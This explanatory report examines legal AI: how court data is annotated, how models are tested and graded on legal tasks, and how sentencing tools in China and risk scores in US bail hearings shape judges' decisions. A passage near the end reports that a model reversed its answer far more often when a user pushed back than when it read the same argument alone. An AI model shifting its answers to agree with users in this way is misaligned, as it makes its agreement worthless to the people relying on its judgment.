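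Many of the experts' disagreements concerned the line between fact and law. In one case, a company claimed it could withhold its own performance because it had no electricity. An article of the Civil Code allows this only if the other side's failure is sufficiently serious. The court found no proof that the company had been without power permanently, and rejected the claim. One expert did not think the court was applying the article, since the passage reads much like a finding of fact. The other expert and the adjudicator thought the court was applying the seriousness requirement.

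Floro and colleagues also compared the disputes with the errors of a system that combined several models. Of its 66 false positives, 45 were on disputed pairs, partly because those pairs contained 56% of all the negative labels. But the system also had a higher error rate on them, wrongly answering "yes" on 14.3% of the disputed negatives and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. Its confidence predicted its accuracy much less well on disputed pairs. A developer could not discover these differences from a dataset that kept only the adjudicator's answers.

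### The doctrinal paradox

Combining answers becomes harder when a decision has several steps. Suppose three annotators assess a ban on a march. They all accept that the ban has a legitimate aim and strikes an acceptable balance, so the result depends on whether they find it suitable and necessary.

| | Suitable? | Necessary? | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | No | No |
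| Annotator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

A developer who takes a majority on each step and then applies the test will label the ban proportionate, while one who takes a majority on the final verdicts will label it disproportionate. A majority supports each answer in the bottom row, but together the answers are inconsistent. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can arise in any court with several judges.

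The instructions also don't specify whether annotators should assess each step as if the measure had passed the earlier ones, and they need to know this. On a strict definition of "necessary", C's answers contradict each other. If the ban does nothing for public safety, having no ban would serve safety just as well and harm the right less, so the ban can't be necessary. C's view makes sense only if "necessary" means that no milder measure would work as well as the ban is supposed to. A developer could tell annotators to stop at the first failed step, but would then have no label for C's view on necessity.

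How often the two methods disagree depends on how divided the annotators are. If each annotator has a 60% chance of accepting each step, independently of the other answers, the methods disagree in about 12% of cases. With a 90% chance, they disagree in about 4%. When a measure has to pass every step, taking a majority on each step finds more measures proportionate, and the methods never disagree in the other direction.

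The direction reverses when any one feature is enough for a violation. Three people might each see only one problem in a photo of a dog: one thinks it is large, another thinks it is badly groomed, and the third thinks it is aggressive. Each would conclude that the dog breaks the rule, although two out of three reject each feature. Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this by applying the rule to each person's answers before averaging.

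The better method depends on the purpose. A system that predicts outcomes should follow the final verdicts if the court it models votes on outcomes. A system that drafts reasons may need the majority answer on each step, but its reasons could then support a result that most annotators rejected. If the dataset keeps each annotator's answers, as the German proportionality dataset does, a developer can calculate both and send the conflicting cases to a lawyer.

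### Keeping the full spread of answers

A developer can also record the votes themselves. *Hate Speech According to the Law* turned the votes of its three experts into four labels. A tweet was "prosecutable" if all three thought so, "likely prosecutable" with two votes, "unlikely prosecutable" with one, and "not prosecutable" with none. Balagopalan and colleagues went further and trained their models on all 20 answers for each item as separate examples. A model trained this way can learn that an item is contested.

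Published votes may contain less disagreement than one would expect. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* examined 17,604 allegations before the Strasbourg court and found that the judges were divided on only about 7%. In seven-judge Chambers, around 60% of the divided votes had a single dissenter. Judges vote after discussing the case, which probably removes some of their initial differences. The study's models reproduced the distribution of votes poorly, so keeping the votes does not ensure that a model will learn from them.

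A small panel's vote is also a very rough guide to what the profession thinks. A two-to-one split could easily come from a question on which lawyers are evenly divided or one on which 90% agree. Like kappa, the vote doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because they read the standard differently or because someone was careless. Asking each annotator for a short reason would help, but it would take more of their time.

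### Language models as annotators

Language models can label thousands of cases for much less money than lawyers. The University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2026) presents a study in which Schepers, Bruijn and colleagues compared GPT-4o with law students and senior scholars on decisions of a United Nations human rights committee. GPT-4o matched human accuracy on basic information and cost far less, but it missed many complex legal citations, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The students found citations more reliably but made careless errors and formatted their answers inconsistently. The researchers relied on labels that several experts had produced and reviewed, rather than treating either set of answers as correct.

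Other results also depend heavily on the task. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* had a language model sort sentences that explain legal concepts. The model agreed with the other annotators about as well as the average member of a group of well-trained students. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested models on two legal datasets with expert labels. Four models scored between 80% and 87% on CUAD, a dataset of contract clauses, but only 37% to 48% on FoDS, which asks what function a section of a court decision serves. Telling the models to reason step by step usually lowered their scores slightly.

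*Lawma*, which covers 260 legal labelling tasks, found that commercial models generally fell short of what legal work requires. Small models with a little extra training on legal labels did much better. This approach reduces human labelling but does not eliminate it, because people still have to label the training examples. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

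Agreement between models would be hard to interpret even if the models were better. Tseng and colleagues had three models label the same items, read each other's reasons and answer again. After two rounds the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets, but they sometimes settled on a wrong answer when one of them had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong, while the other models often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

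*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) discusses three models that labelled privacy policies and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The paper attributes the agreement to a clear prompt and a manageable task, and warns that models from different companies probably share training data. Their agreement may therefore only reflect shared sources, whereas agreement among three lawyers about what is reasonable is some evidence of professional opinion.

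A stronger test compares a model with individual experts. In *LEXam* (2025), three Swiss-trained lawyers graded 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10, and their grades differed by almost two points on average. *LEXam* then left out one lawyer at a time and checked whether that lawyer's grade or the grade from a group of models was closer to the other two lawyers' grades. The models' grade was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which lawyer was left out. This result is impressive, but the test favours moderate grades. A group of models that avoids extreme grades will often be closer to two of the lawyers than a third lawyer with firm views is, even when the third lawyer is right.

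Language models may be most useful for finding the cases that people need to discuss. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed. The texts were not legal ones, but if the pattern holds for court decisions, a developer could have several models label every case and pay lawyers to study those on which the models disagree. The lawyers would also need to check a random sample of the other cases, because a mistake shared by all the models would not produce a disagreement.

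## Training and testing a model on the labels

Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn to rely on patterns with no legal meaning, because training reinforces its use of any pattern in the text that helps predict the label. Testing on unseen cases often fails to expose this, because the test cases usually come from the same source and contain the same patterns.

### Predicting violations from paragraph numbers

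*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* describes a model trained on the older Strasbourg dataset, which counts thousands of inadmissible applications as "non-violations". The model read the facts of each case and predicted whether the court had found a violation, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.81. Its score fell to 0.51 when the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases.

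A model could predict the label from the numbering of the facts because of how the court lays out its documents. In a judgment on an admissible case, a section on procedure comes before the facts, so the facts start at a higher number than in a decision on an inadmissible case. The dataset left out the procedure section but kept the original numbering, so low numbers usually went with the label "non-violation".

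The word "represented" had a similar effect. Decisions on inadmissible cases open the facts with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In judgments, that sentence appears in the procedure section, which was missing from the data. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped. The length of the text and the country involved also helped predict the label, though neither is a reason to find a violation.

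The researchers looked for such clues with decision trees, very simple models that ask a series of yes-or-no questions about which words appear. They removed the words a tree relied on, trained another tree, and repeated the process. An expert on the court then sorted the removed words into legally relevant ones and distractors, which took her much less time than annotating whole cases. Finally, they retrained the large model to minimise

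error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in predicting the distractors

A second component predicts each distractor, such as the country, from the large model's internal representation of the case. The minus sign rewards the large model for making those predictions less accurate, and λ sets the weight of that reward.

The corrections barely reduced accuracy. A model trained without paragraph numbers scored 0.83, and one with all the corrections scored 0.82. To see what the models relied on, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced each model's predictions with those an expert had marked as relevant. On the test cases, 30% of the original model's paragraphs matched the expert's, against 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. For the fully corrected model, the figure was 34%. The original model therefore predicted most outcomes correctly while relying on relevant paragraphs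 hardly more often than chance would produce, and the corrected model relied on them only slightly more.

### Testing a model that never saw the labels

Developers can now skip this kind of training and ask a general language model to assess a case. The labels are then used only to check its answers. This prevents the model from learning a dataset's quirks during training, but it creates other problems for testing. The internet text used to train the model may have included the judgment or news about it. The model may also have learned which side usually wins. Its answer can depend on the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

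Raina and colleagues tried to limit the first problem by choosing 30 Strasbourg judgments published since April 2025, all on Article 10, the right to freedom of expression. GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so it could still include about half of them. The researchers thought it unlikely that the model had memorised these cases, since few people had discussed them. Testing an older model would have been safer, but the results would have been less informative about current systems.

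GPT-5.4 received the facts and the relevant national law, as set out in the judgment, and a list of the earlier cases the court had cited. That list is a useful hint that nobody would have before a real decision. The model then wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. The researchers compared three prompts:

- The basic prompt described the task and the format of the answer.
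- The expert prompt also set out the court's four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed it to, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.
- The guide prompt had GPT-5.4 work out the steps from the court's official guide to Article 10 and then follow them.

Three senior law students compared the assessments for 22 of the cases with the court's reasoning. They scored each step from 1 to 5 for how fully it covered what the court had considered, or 0 if the step was missing. Three other language models did the same.

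| Prompt | Steps present | Average step score, students | Average step score, models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 0.82 |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 0.77 |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| Always answer "violation" | – | – | – | 0.77 |

The expert prompt produced the best reasoning but no better predictions than always answering "violation". The basic prompt's accuracy was higher by a single case (18 correct out of 22 instead of 17). Across all 60 rated assessments, the average step score was 4.27 for those with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones.

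Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for judging the reasoning. That is right for this test, but only five of its 22 cases ended without a violation, so accuracy could hardly have tracked the quality of the reasoning even if the two were related.

### Where the reasoning fell short

The students found the final step, necessity, the weakest under all three prompts. *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned a prison's refusal to pass on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, shows why. The court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, since they could not trust such pages as they could a published book. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point.

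The model also had trouble with the second step. Under the expert prompt, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful, but went on to the next steps as if the question were still open. A court has to decide the point, because an unlawful interference violates Article 10 whatever its aim. The model also relied on a Turkish ruling that a higher Turkish court later overturned. However, the court accepted that the interference was lawful partly because the parties agreed on this, and the model's materials did not include their submissions.

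GPT-5.4 cited more of the facts than it needed, about 21 paragraphs per case compared with the court's 13. But it never cited a nonexistent paragraph, and it found more than 80% of the available paragraphs that the court relied on.

These ratings cover only the assessment that GPT-5.4 wrote out. Before writing it, the model generated an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of reasoning, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI does not show users this text. The written reasons may therefore differ from whatever produced the prediction, which is the problem Ebrahimi Afrouzi raised with his syntax monster.

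### Using models as graders

Expert reading is slow, so developers often have a language model grade the answers. In the Article 10 study, three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did, but their scores for individual steps correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match). The models agreed with each other much more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). Raina and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a scoring pattern of their own and should not replace human graders.

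The students' low agreement complicates this conclusion. Alpha makes their disagreement look worse than it was, because most of their scores were 4 or 5 and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Still, the low agreement makes their average an unreliable standard. By a common formula, the average of three raters with an agreement of 0.09 has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect grader could be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, so GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks less poor. The study gives good reason to distrust small differences in either set of scores.

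*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap when it tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Model | Examining committee | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
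| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three models zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The committee knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made it harsher, but it also identified specific mistakes, such as citations of provisions that do not exist. All four models are now old, so the marks are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The lesson about grading is more durable, because even with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, GPT-4o passed texts that experts would have disqualified.

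### The same appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

These tests all compare a model's output with a court's answer or reasoning. Another method is to change a detail of the case and see whether the model's decision changes. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did this by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students.

The participants decided an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The main legal question was whether he could be guilty without having "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

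Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. This gives four versions of the case, and GPT-4o decided each one 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

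| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports acquittal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports acquittal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Changing the precedent lowered the share of convictions GPT-4o upheld from 98% to 76%, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges, by contrast, upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions overall and 93% of the unsympathetic one's, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

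Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a "formalist", meaning that it applies the law and disregards everything else, while the judges are "realists", who also respond to considerations outside the law. The pattern is weaker than these names suggest. Nearly all of the judges' response to sympathy comes from the first row, and the percentages imply that only about ten judges decided that version. The judges were also, oddly, much more likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction when the precedent favoured him. GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was not binding, so it was free to do this, but it may also tend to uphold decisions because most real appeals fail.

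None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If sympathy did influence them, a dataset built from those reasons would not record that influence, and a model trained on the reasons could not learn it directly.

Different prompts did not make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges consider sympathy, sympathy still made no significant difference, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and added policy arguments. Sympathy affected its answers only when it assessed the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, and they report that it then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

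### Results for other models

The researchers ran the experiment 14 more times, using GPT-4o at other settings and six other models. In 12 of these runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were the two GPT-4.1 runs. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still far from them, as its rates differed from theirs by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60.

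Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs in which models read the full documents, and in one of those four the effect was in the wrong direction. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have left out the cues about the defendant's character. This is doubtful, because the cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

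In a later experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided. The court had to choose between Kansas law, which caps some damages, and Nebraska law, under which the injured passenger could recover more money. The experiment varied where the accident happened, which side seemed more sympathetic, and whether a rule or a standard governed the choice of law. GPT-5 made no errors. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

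GPT-5's perfect score is easiest to interpret where a rule decided the case. Under a standard, the "correct" outcome is the one the experiment's designers think the standard requires. GPT-5's outcome matched theirs every time, but a judge who disagreed with them may have weighed the same considerations differently.

Models can also differ on value judgements. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other party would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Legal scholars have argued about this question for decades, so neither answer is simply an error. But a court that replaced one model with the other would get the opposite advice in almost every case, and testing only the first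 model would not reveal this.

### Is departing from the judges an error?

If GPT-4o and the judges disagree about the war crimes appeal, someone has to decide which of them did better. The case for the model is that a defendant's regret after a war has little to do with whether the law requires specific direction, and that two defendants who did the same thing should get the same answer. Research on bail in New York supports this view. State law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was, which is part of the reason a model could predict better than they did.

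Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that it decided much as the students did, so anyone who thinks it was better must also think students would make better judges than professionals. This does not follow, because students could be better at setting sympathy aside in one appeal and still be worse at assessing witnesses, running a trial or noticing that a rule has produced a bad result.

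Their other, stronger argument is that judges who are free to depart from the law can avoid results that almost everyone would regard as absurd, as the court did in *Riggs v Palmer* when it stopped a murderer from inheriting. But the court in *Riggs* gave its reason openly, so the dissenting judges could attack it and later courts could decide whether to follow it. The judges in the experiment never mentioned sympathy, and a prosecutor who lost because of it would not have known what to challenge. On this narrow point, the model's behaviour looks like an improvement.

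That does not make it a better judge overall, because the experiment only included a bad reason for departing from precedent. A model that never departs from precedent would score perfectly, but it would also have let Elmer Palmer inherit. To find out whether a model can distinguish justified departures from unjustified ones, researchers would need to add versions of the case in which a departure is justified.

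### How far the better advocate wins

A judge should listen to argument but should not simply side with the more skilful lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how models handle this. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had been divided, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Models then decided the cases in 20 different set-ups. In each trial, the deciding model read one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

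For any two advocates, the measure of persuadability is

|wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. If A wins 75 of 100 trials and B wins 25, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

The scores, averaged over all pairs of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time.

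A good judge should also prefer better arguments, so these figures don't prove that the models were too easily persuaded. "Stronger" only means more successful with the models. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did. The models rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. No human judges decided the cases, so there is no figure for how often a skilful lawyer would sway them.

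The order of the arguments is a cleaner test because it has no legal relevance. Reversing it changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes are ordinary randomness. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time in one set-up, so two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases by chance (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Reversing the order changed 11% of its results, which is within that range. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but reversing the order changed 18% of its results.

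The model with the 58% figure was GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, and it had one of the lowest persuadability scores. It seems to have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, and the main measure does not separate this inability from independence of mind.

Suttle and Lillis also gave each model a single argument against the answer it had reached on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw only the argument, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its first answer. The researchers see this as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A judge therefore learns very little from such a system's agreement if she has kept questioning it until it agreed.

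### A test procedure

A court that wants to test a system for assessing whether bans on demonstrations are proportionate should start with cases the model cannot have seen. The safest method is to record the model's assessments while the cases are still pending and compare them with the judgments afterwards. This also avoids testing the model on facts that a judge has written with the outcome in mind. The labels used to score the model must answer the same question the model is asked, because people who only label facts report more violations than people who judge the violation directly.

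The testers should then compare the model with the majority baseline and with a simple program that sees only the country, the length of the text and individual words. If the simple program does nearly as well, they should look for clues like the paragraph numbers. They also need enough cases to measure accuracy precisely. If the model gets 18 of 22 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of telling 82% accuracy from a 77% baseline, they would need about 530 cases. Few courts hear that many disputes about demonstrations, so the testers may have to report that they cannot tell whether the model beats the baseline. They should also report recall separately for bans the court upheld and bans it struck down.

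Next, the testers should change the facts. Some changes should make no difference, such as the name of the group that wants to march or the order of the two sides' arguments. Others should matter, such as adding that the police could have protected the public by moving the march to another street. A model has to pass both kinds of test, because one that always gives the same answer would pass the first. The testers should run every version several times, including the original. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 GPT-4o decisions with the same settings, 24 came out differently.

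A grader can record whether the model reached a clear conclusion at each step of the proportionality test, whether the facts support that conclusion, and whether the final answer follows from the steps. An overall mark would hide a mistake like the unresolved second step in *Tergek*. Model graders agreed with the law students on missing steps at least 96% of the time, so they can help to find them, but they should not make the final decision on whether a step is sound.

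Finally, several experts should read the assessments without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The sample should mix the model's assessments with ones by human lawyers, all in the same format, and include some with wrong predictions. The experts should give their marks before seeing the court's decision, so that they do not penalise a sound argument just because the court chose another. They may still reject the reasons behind correct predictions, as legal experts did with most of the passages extracted from Namazov and colleagues' model. If the experts also disagree with each other about the human lawyers' texts, the court should not blame the model alone for a low mark.

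## How coded judgements change court decisions

Even a thoroughly tested system can change the decisions it was built to describe. A dataset of past sentences records what judges did, but once a court shows a judge the usual sentence and asks her to explain any departure from it, the usual sentence starts to work as a norm. Her decision may then become training data for the next version.

### Similar cases and deviation warnings in China

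Chinese courts use two tools. A similar-case system extracts features such as the criminal act and the defendant's later conduct from the documents in a new case, then suggests past judgments that share them. A deviation-warning system compares the judge's draft with those judgments. Shuai (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* ("The Practical Possibilities and Necessary Limits of AI-Assisted Judging"), describes a version that alerts the judge if her decision clearly differs from 85% of similar judgments by her own court and higher courts. If she keeps her decision, the system sends it to the head of her division for discussion.

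Suppose a judge wants to give a thief six months, but 90 of 100 similar cases ended in a year or more. She can avoid the discussion by changing the sentence to twelve months, even though both sentences may be lawful. Shuai expects judges to prefer this easier option. Where the law leaves a decision to the judge, Shuai would let her ignore the warning without adverse consequences, unless a formal review of the case begins.

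By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that could suggest similar cases automatically, according to Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Watched Judge"). China Justice Observer explains that the suggested cases are not a legal basis for a decision, only examples of how to apply the statutes. Even so, Xu's *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System* analysed more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that compulsory searches for similar cases had significantly widened the influence of past cases.

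The search can also favour one side of an unsettled legal question. Chinese courts once disagreed about whether taking someone's virtual property was theft or a computer crime. Shuai notes that the system suggested cases under whichever charge the prosecutor had chosen, so the judge saw only one side of the disagreement. The software easily recognises the phrase "surrendered voluntarily" as a reason for leniency, but it may miss the same reason in a description of a suspect who ran to the police station after his sister scolded him. A judge who correctly reduced that suspect's sentence could then appear to be departing from the norm.

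### What is known about the effects

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) reports from fieldwork that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province said that a platform that drafts whole judgments offers "multiple-choice justice". Some judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it.

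Fan adds that courts appraise judges using digital records of their work, and the results affect promotion and bonuses. Judges who want a good appraisal therefore do best to limit their discretion. Fan calls the result formal uniformity, meaning that judges agree because of supervision and appraisal. Fan contrasts this with the coherence that comes from judges interpreting the law well, although the two kinds of agreement look the same in a dataset.

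These accounts explain why judges might conform, but not how many sentences change. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports figures for Shanghai's "206" system, which uses more than 50 variables to recommend sentences. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with its support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases handled with the system also took 23% less time.

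This is weak evidence of better sentencing. Prosecutors may have used the system more often in simple cases, which would be quicker and less disputed anyway. The system also assists judges, and two officials who consult the same figure will tend to agree even if the figure is wrong. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the recommendation first struggled to depart from it, even when the facts justified a different sentence. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know the prosecutor is using it.

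### A feedback loop

Suppose three judges sentence similar thefts every year. In the first year they work without a tool. The court then introduces a tool that shows the average of the previous year's sentences, and each judge sets her new sentence halfway between her previous one and that average.

| Year | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months |
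| 2 | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 24 months | 27 months | 6 months |

If these decisions become training data, the record will show judges agreeing more about theft, but the tool produced that agreement. The tool also seems to become more accurate. Its prediction of 24 months is wrong by an average of eight months in the first year and two in the third, although the tool has learned nothing more about theft.

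Warnings would also become stricter. If the system treats any sentence between the previous year's lowest and highest as normal, an 18-month sentence would cause no warning in the second year but would cause one in the fourth, even though neither the law nor the crime had changed.

Whether this is bad depends on why the sentences differed. If the thefts were alike, the offenders now receive more equal treatment. But if Judge A was lenient for a good reason, such as a thief's attempt to return the money, the loop would remove a justified difference.

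Equal sentences can also be equally wrong. Suppose 12 months was the right sentence in all three cases. The average error is 12 months in both the first and third years, but by the third year nobody receives the right sentence. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A Substantive Approach to Standardising Sentencing in the Age of AI"), warns that an algorithm can bring sentences closer to the usual one while the usual one remains far from just. After the riots of 2011, for example, English courts imposed harsh sentences to deter others. A model trained on those cases could recommend equally harsh sentences in ordinary times.

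The example assumes that the judges' own views change with their practice. If Judge A still thought every year that 12 months was right, and moved halfway from there to the average, she would keep giving 18 months and the gap would stop shrinking. Pressure from superiors, or new judges who had seen only the narrower record, could make it shrink again.

### Codified and equitable justice

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) describes a broader change in what people expect from courts. It contrasts *equitable justice*, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, with *codified justice*, which puts standardisation first. AI encourages a shift towards codified justice by offering efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality. As people value these qualities more, they become more willing to accept AI in court.

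The law itself may then change to suit the software. Re and Solow-Niederman imagine AI that decides criminal cases well by focusing on measurable facts. If murder requires a "malignant heart", a human still has to assess that part, and the assessment starts to look like a wasteful distraction. Lawmakers could respond by dropping the moral requirement. This would go further than the sentencing loop, because courts would lose the standard as well as the variety in how judges apply it.

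Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning rules into software also makes them harder to change. Judge-made law often develops when one court departs from earlier decisions and others follow. Warning judges that a decision deviates from earlier ones discourages that first departure, and equity requires the same freedom to depart.

Appeals may offer less protection than they seem to. Ma (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The Reshaping Effects of Judicial AI and Their Limits"), points out that if every level of court uses the same algorithm, the higher court will get the same answer as the lower one. If each level has its own, someone has to ensure the algorithms are equally good. Ma also fears that an algorithm's mistake would spread through the whole system, whereas one judge's mistake usually stays local and other people can correct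 it.

The Chinese evidence gives this argument some support, but AI is not the only cause. Fan notes that long before the new systems arrived, Chinese courts required judges to seek approval for some decisions and appraised their work afterwards. The software made this supervision faster and more continuous.

### Consistency and updating

Consistency is a legal value too, and offenders have good reason to object if their sentence depends on which judge they get. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), studied nearly 50,000 judgments on five types of crime in Beijing. The identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did, but a few departed significantly from the usual practice, some of them for several types of crime.

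Wu Yuhao would have courts look into only the few judges whose overall sentencing differs from their colleagues'. This seems better than a warning about every unusual draft, because a judge can make an occasional exception and still sentence much like her colleagues overall. The approach assumes, however, that her colleagues are usually right.

Courts can also become more consistent without AI. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019) found that guidelines in American states helped reduce differences in sentences between judges and between racial groups. An identifiable body adopts a guideline and can defend or amend it. This is an advantage over an average learned by a model, which nobody has to defend.

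Another option is to show judges past sentences without issuing any warning. Cai says in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Sentencing Information Systems: Foreign Experience and a Chinese Proposal") that such systems helped to balance sentences in several countries, including Canada and Australia. Wang is less impressed, noting that several early systems were shelved, partly because judges preferred guidance from appeal courts.

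The best argument for learning from past cases is that they combine the experience of many judges. Ma reports that the theft model in the 206 system drew on 300,000 cases, far more than any judge could study, and suggests that individual errors can cancel out. But errors cancel out only if they are largely independent. Once judges have seen the average of past decisions, their own decisions no longer provide independent evidence that it is right.

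Developers can partly prevent judicial AI from freezing the law by updating their models. If a legislature halves the penalty for theft, developers can remove the old cases or change the program's rules. Gradual changes in judges' views are harder to capture because they appear in the data only if judges act on them. If the system's warnings discourage judges from doing so, the retrained model will reproduce the old norm.

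A court could reduce this problem by recording each judge's initial decision before she sees the advice. Wu and Lin recommend that judges form an opinion first, and Shuai wants systems to learn from how judges respond to the systems' prompts. The court could also withhold the advice in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results.

### Trials of risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports a US experiment in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases at the first hearing after an arrest. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. In the early data, this information had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

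*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The advice did not make the judge's choices more accurate, and following the tool alone would generally have produced worse ones. In the New York bail research, the models did better than the judges, but the best of those models are much more complex than the Public Safety Assessment, and the studies measured performance differently.

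Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the Shanghai comparison, but the trial has limits. Judges who learn from the scores in some cases may apply what they learned in cases without scores, which would hide part of the effect. The choice of bond also does not fully determine who goes free. Some defendants pay cash bail, while others stay in jail after signing a bond because another authority has asked to hold them.

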